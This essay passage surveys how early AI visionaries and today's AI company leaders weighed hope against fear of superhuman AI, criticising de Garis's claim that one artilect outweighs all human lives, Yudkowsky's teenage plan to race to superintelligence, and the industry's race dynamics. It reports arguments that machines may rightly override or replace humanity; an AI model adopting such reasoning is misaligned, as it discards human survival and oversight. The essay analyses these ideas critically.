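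De Garis derived his figure of billions of deaths by graphing the death tolls of three earlier wars and extending the trend to the end of this century. He put the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million deaths, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million. The result depends almost entirely on how one extends the trend. If the Second World War killed 75 million people and deaths grow by a constant percentage per year from Napoleon onward, a great war in 2090 would kill about 9 billion people. At the rate of growth between the two world wars, it would kill about 90 billion, far more people than there will be. If deaths instead rise by a constant number per year, it would kill about 160 million.

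De Garis's trend also depends on which wars he chose. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed perhaps 20 million people by 1864, as many as de Garis gives for the First World War half a century later. No war since 1945 has killed a tenth as many as the Second World War. A trend in the size of the largest wars also doesn't show how likely another one is, or how likely artilects are to cause it. A war late in this century could still kill billions, but the existence of nuclear weapons is much better evidence for that than de Garis's graph.

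### Counting operations

De Garis often wrote that artilects would be trillions of trillions of times more capable than people. He estimated the brain's rate at 10^16 bit operations a second by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and 10 signals a second. He assumed that a hand-held artilect would have about 10^24 atoms, each storing one bit and able to switch in a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). He put its total at roughly 10^40 operations a second, or 10^24 times the brain's rate. An artilect the size of an asteroid would reach 10^52, or 10^36 times the brain's rate.

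De Garis expected engineers to reach one bit per atom by about 2020. In 2017 researchers at IBM stored a bit on a single atom in a laboratory, but commercial chips are nowhere near this. Heat is a harder problem. A computer must give off a minimum amount of energy each time it erases a bit. At room temperature, a machine erasing 10^40 bits a second would need over a hundred times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He knew that such a machine would explode, so he proposed reversible computing, which avoids erasing information. But the heat from reversible circuits approaches zero only as they run more slowly, and he wanted his atoms to switch a quadrillion times a second.

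Even if someone could build the machine, its speed would not measure its intelligence, because a computer can perform as many operations adding up random numbers as proving theorems. De Garis conceded this in his 2008 paper, where he noted that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's rate but still far from intelligent by human standards.

Even a huge increase in speed can improve a chess program only a little. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examined every possible continuation would need 35 times as many operations for each additional turn it looked ahead. With 10^24 times as many operations, it could look only about 16 turns further, or eight moves by each player. This fits Vinge's half-serious law, in which each doubling of hardware brings the same modest gain. Cleverer programs do much better by ignoring most moves, but their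 improvement comes from the method as well as the speed.

More computing power has made AI systems far more capable, so de Garis was right to think that it mattered. But these figures don't imply that a machine would be a trillion trillion times more intelligent than a person, and it isn't clear what that would mean. His warning doesn't depend on the trillion trillion figure, because a machine only somewhat more intelligent than people could be dangerous. He relied on that figure much more to explain why artilects would be worth the danger.

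### Asking the audience

At the end of his talks, de Garis asked people to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would decide to wipe it out. He expected about 10% to say yes. The votes usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60.

At first he suspected that people were voting almost at random because the ideas were new to them. He began to dwell on the horrors and the Terrans' arguments in his talks, but the votes still split about evenly, and he concluded that they reflected a deep division. However, random votes would also split about evenly, whatever he said in the talks. The polls were informal and had no controls, the voters had all come to hear a brain builder speak, and he did not report how many there were. His question also gave no probability, so one person may have been accepting a risk of one in a million and another a risk of one in two.

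De Garis thought such an even split would make the war more bitter. But he also reported that most people felt strongly both ways and only a minority clearly took one side. People who are torn about artilects seem unlikely to kill their neighbours over them, though a committed minority could still start a war.

### "I'm both"

De Garis himself was torn. His book draft describes both his "religious awe" at the prospect of building godlike creatures and his terror of where it might lead. He would lie awake thinking about how magnificent artilects could be, then wake hours later in a sweat from a recurring nightmare in which they killed his descendants. His second wife's mother had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and he asked whether his work would make him a worse monster than Hitler.

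De Garis (2001) gave a shorter account in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay for Ray Kurzweil's website. He asked whether he was a Cosmist or a Terran and answered, "I'm both." He then asked whether work on artificial brains should stop now and answered, "I think not." He argued that for the next thirty years or so such machines would clean houses, teach children and create great wealth, and that they would become dangerous only later.

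This was a reasonable defence of his research in 2001, when his modules could barely follow a moving line, but it would not justify continuing once the danger was close. It also meant that the people who benefited from his work would not be the ones who suffered for it. De Garis expected to die peacefully in bed before the war began, and feared that it would destroy his grandchildren.

De Garis called that war "almost certain", although the affect heuristic might suggest that a man so enchanted by artilects would play down what they could lead to. He gave no probability that artilects themselves would exterminate humanity, and wrote only that nobody could rule it out.

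### Ten billion lives against one artilect

In the same essay, de Garis wrote that human extinction would be less tragic than failing to create artilects. He acknowledged that this sounds monstrous, but reasoned that a single artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion (10^36) human beings.

Suppose an attempt to build an artilect has a probability p of succeeding and a probability q of killing everyone. If an artilect is worth V human lives and N people are alive, the expected gain is pV and the expected loss is qN. Suppose also that N is ten billion (10^10), V is 10^36, and the attempt is certain to kill everyone, so q is 1. The attempt is still worthwhile unless p is below 10^-26, which is roughly the chance of tossing 86 heads in a row.

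De Garis's fear therefore could not change the decision, however much he learned about the danger. By this calculation, if he thought the attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, he should go ahead whenever p was above 10^-29. If he were certain it would kill everyone, the threshold would rise only to 10^-26.

Moravec was calm because he thought that being replaced by machines need not be a loss. De Garis called extinction the worst calamity in human history, but he weighed it against a good so large that the calamity no longer counted. This is much the same as complacency in value, unless he had good grounds for the number he assigned to that good.

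He did not explain how he arrived at it. In his book draft from the same year, an artilect is worth only 10^24 people, a trillion times fewer. These two values match the two ratios in his 2008 paper, for an asteroid-sized artilect and a hand-held one, so he seems to have assumed that a mind's worth is proportional to the number of operations it performs. On that assumption, a supercomputer that matched the brain's 10^16 operations a second would be worth one human life, even if it only forecast the weather. A data centre running ten thousand times faster would be worth ten thousand lives, and saving it from a fire should take priority over saving a village.

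Intelligence would be a more plausible measure than operations, but people don't usually think that a brilliant person's life is worth several ordinary ones. They do value a human above a mouse, probably because a human can think, feel and plan in ways that a mouse can't. An artilect might have a richer life still, which would be a reason to value it above a human, but not to value it 10^36 times as much.

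Other ways of relating value to computing power give very different answers. If each tenfold increase in operations added the value of one human life, a machine with 10^36 times the brain's rate would be worth 37 people. If each tenfold increase doubled the value, it would be worth about 69 billion. In that case, an attempt that was certain to kill ten billion people would be worthwhile only if it had more than about a one-in-seven chance of success. On either scale, the probabilities and fear matter again.

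De Garis also offered a story instead of a number. In it, a powerful alien visits the Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger, and there will never be an Einstein or a Beethoven. He thought most readers would consider this a tragedy. He argued that preventing artilects would be a tragedy of the same kind, even if people are too limited to imagine what artilects would create. The story gives some support to the idea that greater minds are worth having. But bacteria have no hopes to disappoint, and they survived the evolution of larger life and still far outnumber people, whereas de Garis was prepared to accept the death of everyone alive.

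An artilect might also not be conscious, and a machine that felt nothing might have no more claim to exist than a very fast calculator. With a value as large as 10^36 lives, though, this doubt makes no practical difference. Someone who put the chance of consciousness at one in a billion would still value the artilect at 10^27 lives. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism, because it lets a tiny chance of enormous value override everything else. It would also commit de Garis to obeying anyone who promised him something worth even more, however unlikely they were to keep the promise.

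However, a person who accepted the number would not have to hurry. If a century's delay raised the chance of eventually creating an artilect by even one in a billion, the expected gain would be 10^27 lives. By this calculation, caution is worthwhile whenever it makes creating an artilect more likely, and human survival counts for almost nothing.

### Warning people anyway

De Garis did not act as if he believed his own valuation of an artilect. He wrote in both the essay and the draft that a complete Cosmist would keep quiet about the danger and get on with the work. He publicised it instead, so that humanity could stop the Cosmists if it wanted to. This was reckless by his own valuation, because if his warnings lowered the chance of ever creating an artilect by one in a million, the loss was equivalent to 10^30 human lives.

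De Garis kept up his warnings for almost two decades, calling for a world conference in 1989 and still urging philosophers to take up the subject in 2008. He tried to persuade the ethicist Peter Singer to write a book about it, but Singer replied that he could not decide whether the ideas were those of a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time". By de Garis's account, a few people told him after his talks that he deserved to be killed if he carried on.

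His motives were mixed. The publicity made him well known, and he needed money for his machines. He hoped to be remembered as the "father of the artificial brain" but not as the "father of gigadeath", his word for the killing of billions. He also wrote that his ultimate goal was for at least part of humanity to "go Cosmist", and that he hoped to be the prophet of that dream. His talks won half the audience over to building artilects, so he was recruiting as well as warning. But when the vote came out even, he added more of the Terrans' arguments, which he would hardly have done if he only wanted recruits.

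So fear affected what de Garis said in public, even though it could not affect his calculation. It influenced his research much less. He did not stop or switch to studying how to control artilects, since he had defined them as uncontrollable. When Nason asked why he continued despite the dire consequences, he explained that a strong Cosmist puts artilects above human survival, and asked how many human lives one would "trade" for a single artilect. The heads of AI companies who now warn about the technology while building it rarely describe the choice so bluntly.

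De Garis's position has one real defence, although his conduct looks complacent. He argued that others would build artificial brains even if he failed, and that the time to decide whether to go on would come when the machines threatened to become much smarter than people. His own work did little to bring that time closer. In 2001 he thought that even near-human intelligence would take decades, and that true artilects would not arrive within the 30 to 40 years he had left. By the time AI systems had improved enough to make the decision urgent, he had long since retired from building brains.

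## Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Joy, 1996 to 2008

Good, Moravec, Vinge and de Garis are a biased sample of the people who hoped for superhuman machines. Later writers remember them largely because they both hoped for such machines and feared them. Enthusiasts whose hope kept them from seeing the danger would have written nothing about extinction, so nobody looking for early warnings would find them.

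The four writers can show that hope doesn't always hide the danger of superhuman AI, but not how often it does. If a hundred people had published hopeful forecasts before 2000, and hope had blinded ninety of them to the danger, someone who read only the other ten would find no blindness.

Three other writers might support the complacency claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible and later decided that he had been disastrously wrong. Ray Kurzweil is the best-known optimist in the field, and Bill Joy, who accused him of understating the danger, wanted some research to stop. These three are not a random sample either. People still read Yudkowsky's early essays mainly because he recanted, and enthusiasts who never recanted are harder to find.

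### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky, an American who taught himself instead of going to high school, was seventeen when he put "Staring into the Singularity" on the web in November 1996. His announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), says the essay includes an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes Yudkowsky's opening argument, which starts from the premise that computing speed doubles every two years. Once AIs as intelligent as people do the research, the next doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the doubling after that takes one year, and the one after that six months. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + …) add up to four years, within which computing speed would increase without limit. The argument assumes that every doubling needs the same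 amount of research and that there are no physical limits on computing speed. Yudkowsky's figures gave a date of 2021, but he wrote that he would "like to do it sooner".

When another member of the mailing list suggested that all this was a kind of worship, Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996) that superintelligences would be ethical and would not kill people. He reasoned that an intelligent mind asks what each of its goals is for. Most human goals come from drives that evolved without any justification. A far more intelligent mind would question all its goals and search for one that justified itself. Such a goal would be valid for every mind, so the machine would do what was truly right. He thought built-in rules like Asimov's could only interfere with this and might backfire.

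Yudkowsky did not show that a self-justifying goal exists, or that a mind that found one would feel bound by it. A machine might understand a moral argument perfectly and still not change its behavior. He considered that life might have no objective meaning, but wrote that in that case he didn't care "if we get ground up for spare atoms".

By 1997 Yudkowsky had turned his argument for building a superintelligence into a calculation, which he reconstructs in a 2008 blog post, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. In it, m is the probability that life has meaning. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that case adds (1 − m) × 0 to the value of any plan and doesn't affect which plan is best. If life has meaning, there is a right thing to do, and a superintelligence is the best way to discover it. He concluded that people should build one, however small m is.

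The calculation omits a third case, in which no argument would sway every possible mind but people still care whether they live. Suppose this case has a 30% chance and an indifferent machine would then kill everyone, while the other 70% is the chance that morality binds all minds. If the gain in the second case is 1 and the loss in the first is 10, the expected value of building the machine is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10, or −2.3.

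### A new reason for the same plan

In 1997 or 1998 Yudkowsky joined a debate about molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building machines atom by atom. Some enthusiasts expected defence against it to be easy, and talked about impregnable diamond walls. Yudkowsky objected that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls realising during this argument that all intelligent life on Earth was at risk. He decided he must have missed the risk before because he was "too emotionally attached to the benefits".

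Yudkowsky was making this complacency claim about himself while still in his teens. It changed his plans very little. He still wanted to build AI as fast as possible, but now he wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology did.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) forecast that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened. He thought that at the current rate, nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010 and AI would take until 2020. So he wanted to finish AI by 2010, preferably by 2005. He wrote that people could not "afford to be picky, at all" about which kind of Singularity they got. He planned to oppose regulation and, if necessary, move the project to Australia or China. Like Good, he was in a hurry largely because he was afraid. But the weapons he feared still do not exist, and racing to finish AI before they arrived would have left less time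 to make it safe.

The plan also contains advice on winning people over. Yudkowsky wanted readers to get excited about the Singularity before they read a long discussion of its risks, because someone attached to the hope might find it easier to accept that the risks were necessary. But he considered it unethical to use that attachment to convince people that there were no risks.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that when he promised ethical superintelligences, he had not realised that the ultimate good might mean taking humanity apart for its atoms. If the machines needed atoms and did not value people, he wrote, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides and said he had no idea which were right, but he gave an 85% chance that, beyond some level of intelligence, rational goals were certain to displace arbitrary ones. He warned against trying to give a superintelligence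 lasting human goals, which he called improbable and "incredibly dangerous". Alignment researchers, including Yudkowsky, have since spent decades looking for a way to do something similar.

By this time Yudkowsky was complacent mainly about what humanity's heirs would value. He didn't know what they would want, but he was prepared to let them decide. In *Dreams of Transcendence* (1999) he hoped for "endless growth for every human being", but he put serving the ultimate good first, whatever it turned out to be.

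### A donor who might not want to die

Yudkowsky's change of mind began with what seemed a small flaw in the argument. In 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, another of his 2008 posts, it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky had just helped to found. Yudkowsky thought it would be wrong to take Atkins's money for a project that ignored this preference, so he started working out how programmers could give an AI a fallback morality.

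*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was a book-length design for a benevolent machine. The AI would treat its goals as an imperfect record of what its programmers had meant, so it would have a reason to welcome their corrections. This explained why a machine might be docile, which Good had never done, but the programmers would still have to build this attitude in correctly before the machine could outwit them.

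Yudkowsky recalls in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that even then he regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless. He repeated the usual arguments against banning technologies and wanted the institute to start coding as soon as it had the money. He now took the danger seriously enough to write a book about it, but he still acted complacently by not slowing down.

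Yudkowsky stopped in late 2002. By then he better understood optimisation, the process by which a mind steers the world toward a target, and could see that a powerful mind might steer toward almost anything, and that few of those targets would leave people alive. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes looking back at his 1997 proposals and realising what they would have done. He had always worn a seat belt because he knew that he could die, but he had felt that the future was indestructible. He now understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his arguments were. He concluded that he had to say he was not ready to write code, although he would lose status among people who were.

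### Hope or a mistaken theory of morality

In some of these posts, Yudkowsky blames hope. He writes that he read about technology through a lens of hope and optimism, and in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) traces his belief in moral superintelligences to his love of intelligence. But *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* says that his ultimate flaw was demanding less rigour of his own position than of his opponents', not his love of intelligence or his enthusiasm for technology.

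These explanations are compatible if hope made a bad theory attractive and the theory then made caution look pointless. He recalls asking whether he was allowed to believe the ideas he liked, and whether he was forced to believe the ones he disliked. But the theory must have mattered in its own right, because after he abandoned it he was still hopeful but no longer complacent. In 2008 he still called intelligence the lever that lifts worlds, and considered death and old age the worst cards people are dealt.

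People have also made the same mistake without placing any hope in machines. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates argues that nobody who truly knows what is good will choose to do wrong. A reader persuaded by this might expect a superintelligence to be virtuous without being enthusiastic about it.

Yudkowsky's memories aren't reliable enough to settle the matter. He says he doesn't trust his reconstruction of the 1997 argument, and that rereading his old work would be too painful. In one of the 2008 posts, he writes that he had assumed progress toward superintelligence was "a pure good without a hint of danger" until he began to work on AI morality. But he had discussed extinction in 1998, and his 1999 message *Comparative AI disasters* describes how an AI of his own and one designed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom might go wrong. He also wrote the posts to teach readers about errors in reasoning,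 which gave him a reason to simplify the story of his own error.

Still, Yudkowsky is the strongest evidence for the complacency claim among these writers. The pattern appears in his 1996 message, so the evidence doesn't depend on his later recollections. He was a teenager who adored intelligence and had found an argument that it would always be kind. He also recognized his own bias in about 1998 but kept his plan for four more years, which is discouraging.

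### Kurzweil's better than even chance

Kurzweil, who had earlier invented a reading machine for blind people, predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's computing power by about 2020 and that people and machines would no longer be clearly distinct by the end of the 21st century. The book also describes microscopic robots that fail to stop copying themselves and consume everything around them. It reprints a long warning by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, that people could come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.

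Joy's essay quotes Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and as adding that people have always accused him of being an optimist. This could mean a chance of failure of almost one in two, and even if he meant a 60% chance of success, he was accepting a 40% chance of disaster. Kurzweil wanted the technology, so his estimate is evidence against the idea that hope makes the danger seem remote, though Joy may be right that it was too generous.

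Kurzweil gave the danger much more space in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which has a chapter on the promise and peril of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he includes AI. He calculates that runaway nanobots could turn all living matter into about 10^39 nanobots in about three and a half hours, through some 130 doublings of 100 seconds each, although he thinks practical obstacles would slow them down.

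Kurzweil recommends a crash programme to develop defences against engineered viruses. He would also require nanobots to fetch their instructions from a secure central computer, so that they couldn't copy themselves in the wild, and would eventually want defensive nanobots to patrol for rogue ones. The history of computer viruses encourages him, because they have done far less harm than the internet has done good. But programmers usually learn to stop a computer virus only after it has infected someone's computer. By Kurzweil's figures, nanobots that had consumed a thousandth of all living matter would need only another 17 minutes to consume the rest. He accepts that the defences would have to be in place before an outbreak.

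Kurzweil's plan for AI is much weaker. He hopes that machines will share human values if people cultivate liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge today. "If this sounds vague, it is," he writes, explaining that no purely technical safeguard can work because a greater intelligence will always find a way around it. This is as bleak as anything in Vinge, but Kurzweil doesn't conclude that anyone should slow down. He expects people to merge with the machines and considers the resulting civilisation human, so he has less reason to treat the machines as rivals.

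Kurzweil described the dangers in detail but expressed little fear of them. He wrote that people who think about future technology tend to pass through wonder and then dread before realising that the only responsible course is to pursue the benefits while managing the dangers.

Kurzweil was much more open about his fear of death. His father died when he was 22, and he was taking about 250 supplement pills a day in the hope of living until medicine could stop ageing. Someone with that aim has much to lose from delay. More than 55 million people died each year in the mid-2000s, out of about 6.5 billion. Even if the technology would have saved all of them, and counting only people then alive, a year's delay would have been worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.9 percentage points. A man who put the total risk at anything like 40% should have been very interested in such a delay.

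### Joy's case for relinquishment

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his unease to autumn 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a technology conference. When he read an advance copy of Kurzweil's book, he was dismayed to find some merit in a passage it quoted from Kaczynski, because one of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured his friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. He then read in Moravec's *Robot* that biological species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors".

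Joy had not taken such forecasts seriously before because he expected computers to stop improving at their usual rate in about 2010. Progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that this rate might continue until 2030, making computers a million times as powerful. Like Vinge, he grew more afraid because he had become more confident that the technology would work.

Joy thought the new technologies were worse than nuclear weapons. A small group might make an engineered plague with knowledge and ordinary equipment, without the rare materials and large facilities that a bomb requires. A plague or a nanobot can also copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He therefore proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. The treaties banning biological and chemical weapons encouraged him. Under his proposal,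 inspectors would check laboratories and companies, and scientists would swear an oath not to work on weapons of mass destruction and would report colleagues who did.

Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real, and said that in their public debates he often defended Joy's claim that such dangers were possible. But he thought that broad relinquishment would deprive sick and poor people of enormous benefits and would need a totalitarian government to enforce it. It would also drive the research underground, where the least responsible people would carry on without the knowledge needed for defence. He preferred what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a rule against nanobots that can reproduce in the natural environment.

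Kurzweil's objection about defence is a good one for viruses, because the same biology can produce both vaccines and weapons. It is weaker for AI, where by his own account no technical defence can work. He and Joy also disagreed less than their reputations suggest. In October 2005 they wrote a joint article for The New York Times condemning the American government for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. Kurzweil was asking for one piece of knowledge to be suppressed, which was Joy's proposal on a small scale.

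### Why Joy was readier to stop

Joy was certainly more frightened than Kurzweil, but it isn't clear that he thought disaster much more probable. He gave no estimate himself, but cited Kurzweil's odds and those of the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more. He found neither encouraging, and noted that they leave out terrible outcomes short of extinction. Two people who agree on a one-in-three chance of disaster can still disagree about whether to proceed if one of them sees much more to gain.

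Joy saw less to gain, though he was not against technology. He had helped write some of the software on which the internet grew, and he expected great good from genetics. But he neither believed in nor much wanted the largest promised gain, immortality, which relinquishment would mean giving up. He doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines would still be themselves, or even human, and he denied that robots would be humanity's children. Toward the end of the essay he turns to the Dalai Lama, who holds that love and compassion make people happy more than material progress does.

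Different values therefore explain Joy's readiness to stop better than a higher estimate of risk does. This loosely fits the complacency claim, since of the two men, Joy wanted the prize less and took the danger more seriously. But his judgment about downloading is a philosophical argument, which someone could accept without being less hopeful by temperament. Comparing two writers also can't show whether the fear or the doubts about the prize came first.

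Joy himself continued to develop software. He wrote that his work might one day help others build the technology that replaced humanity, and that this made him feel "very uncomfortable". He wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe that the work made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine that day coming. He stayed at Sun until 2003.

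## Hope and fear among AI developers and researchers, 2015 to 2026

Like Joy, the founders of today's leading AI companies warned early on that the technology might destroy civilisation, but they built it anyway. De Garis had done the same before them, but his artificial brains achieved little, whereas their systems now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

### The founders' warnings

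In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was giving similar warnings and in 2017 called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for international coordination to halt the race to superintelligence and quotes both men in support.

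In December 2015 Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI. The organization said in its first announcement that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do if people built or used it wrongly.

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, finds it paradoxical that "some of the most aggressive pursuers of the technology" signed it. Unlike Moravec, the signatories treated extinction as a real loss, ranking it with nuclear war. But the statement includes no estimate of the probability of extinction and no commitment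 to act.

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, has written about his hopes and fears in separate essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He wrote that he usually talked about the risks because market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while the risks depended much more on what people did. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he discussed the risks at length, including AI systems with aims of their own, engineered plagues, and dictatorships that AI would make very hard to overthrow.

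Amodei also said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports this as a 25% chance of human extinction, but his words are broader and would also cover a permanent dictatorship. Even so, few people would accept a one-in-four chance of disaster from anything else, so he does not seem to be hiding the danger from himself.

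Some critics suspect that the warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Advertising can't easily explain what Altman wrote in 2015, when he had no AI company to promote. His tone has changed since then. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he borrowed Vinge's image of a black hole and wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In 2026 Altman complained that the industry had not done enough to explain AI's potential benefits, according to *AI面临失控？* ("Is AI slipping out of control?"), an article by Yang Chen on a Chinese financial news site.

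Altman sounded less gloomy about AI as his company profited from it, which fits the complacency claim rather well. But he may also have found AI systems easier to control than he expected, or become more careful about what he said in public.

### "Someone other than Google"

Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, asked why AI laboratories are building a technology that they say might destroy the world. Altman had given his answer in a May 2015 email to Musk, which later became public in a lawsuit between them. He thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first.

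Anthropic gives the same reason in more detail. It describes its position as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei added that if one company did not build such systems, others would do so nearly as fast. Vinge made the same argument about competition, but Anthropic also claims that it matters who wins.

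The argument for joining the race can be sound. Suppose a careless company would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one a 10% chance. If the careful company enters the race and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to about 17%. With some eight billion people alive, each percentage point could mean 80 million lives, so a founder who feared AI might feel obliged to join.

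But a new competitor also makes everyone else hurry. If the extra pressure raises both companies' risks by more than a fifth, the careful company has made the world more dangerous by entering. It may also attract investors and train engineers who later leave to start companies of their own, as has happened repeatedly. Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk started another AI company after leaving OpenAI. He incorporated it in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

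Each founder could say that he would be more careful than the rest, but they can't all be right. Hope may do more harm when a founder compares his company with its rivals than when he estimates the overall danger. He can be quite realistic about the chance that AI will end in disaster and still overrate his own company. The case for joining the race depends on this comparison, which he is badly placed to make because he chose, leads and partly owns one of the companies.

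In its 2018 charter, OpenAI tried to address the problem of AI developers racing each other. It promised to stop competing and help if a careful project whose values it shared came close to building human-level AI first. This was an unusual promise for a company. But it applied only if OpenAI judged its rival careful enough, and people who found AI companies tend to do so because they don't trust the existing ones.

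### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before quitting, publicly accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence at the risk of human extinction. Klainerman reports that Coxon's posts received more than 170 million views within days. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon argued the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes" of its work.

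Coxon accused the industry of complacency three years after its leaders had signed the extinction statement. The accusation can be true despite their signatures, because it was mainly about the industry's conduct.

Other researchers agreed that the danger was serious. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high".

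The companies' leaders also began to ask for a slowdown. Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models, though in January he had thought that stopping or substantially slowing the technology was unrealistic. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped that slowing down voluntarily would become normal until the industry had shared safety standards. Yang points out that OpenAI was meanwhile aiming to build a fully automated AI researcher in less than two years, which is close to the development that worried Pachocki.

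A company can keep racing while asking everyone to slow down without being hypocritical. It may prefer that all companies slow down but believe that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival. A company with this preference should be willing to accept binding limits if its rivals accept them too. It could publish the conditions under which it would stop, let inspectors check its training runs, and support a law that enforced the limits on everyone. These steps would require much more of the company than asking for voluntary restraint does.

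AI companies have shown some restraint. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in 2026, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-6 Astra, both because the models were so good at hacking. These decisions cost the companies sales, so they are better evidence of serious conduct than an essay is. But they don't stop either company from using its model to build the next one.

Coordinating a slowdown would be hard even if every company wanted one. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks it could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear arms treaties. President Trump has resisted slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

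On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson reports that they invoked a California law on unfair competition and asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They cited incidents in which AI agents had hacked other organisations, and the companies' own statements that AI might destroy humanity. They also rejected the founders' main excuse, arguing in their complaint that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable.

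This reply to the founders is only partly convincing. A drug company could not defend a poisonous drug by saying that a competitor would have sold a worse one. But a regulator can take every version of a drug off the market, while a Californian court can't stop a laboratory in China. The reply is much stronger against companies that say development is inevitable and then oppose rules that would make it less so. If plaintiffs use a company's warnings as evidence against it, the lawsuit could also give other companies a reason to keep their fears to themselves.

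### What 2,778 researchers expected in 2023

Surveys of ordinary AI researchers give a better idea of how often hope and fear go together than founders do, because founders are unusual people with companies to defend. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences or journals. They asked how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

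Most respondents (68.3%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48.4% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Of the pessimists, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Among all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

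About half of the net optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among all respondents the share was 57.8%, which implies about 78% among those who were not net optimists. Optimists were therefore less likely to report a serious risk of catastrophe, as the complacency claim predicts.

However, the question almost guaranteed that result. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so every point they gave to a good outcome left less for the others. If people had filled in the five boxes at random, treating them all alike, the correlation between any two would have been −0.25. The survey shows that respondents often felt both hope and fear, but not whether one reduces the other.

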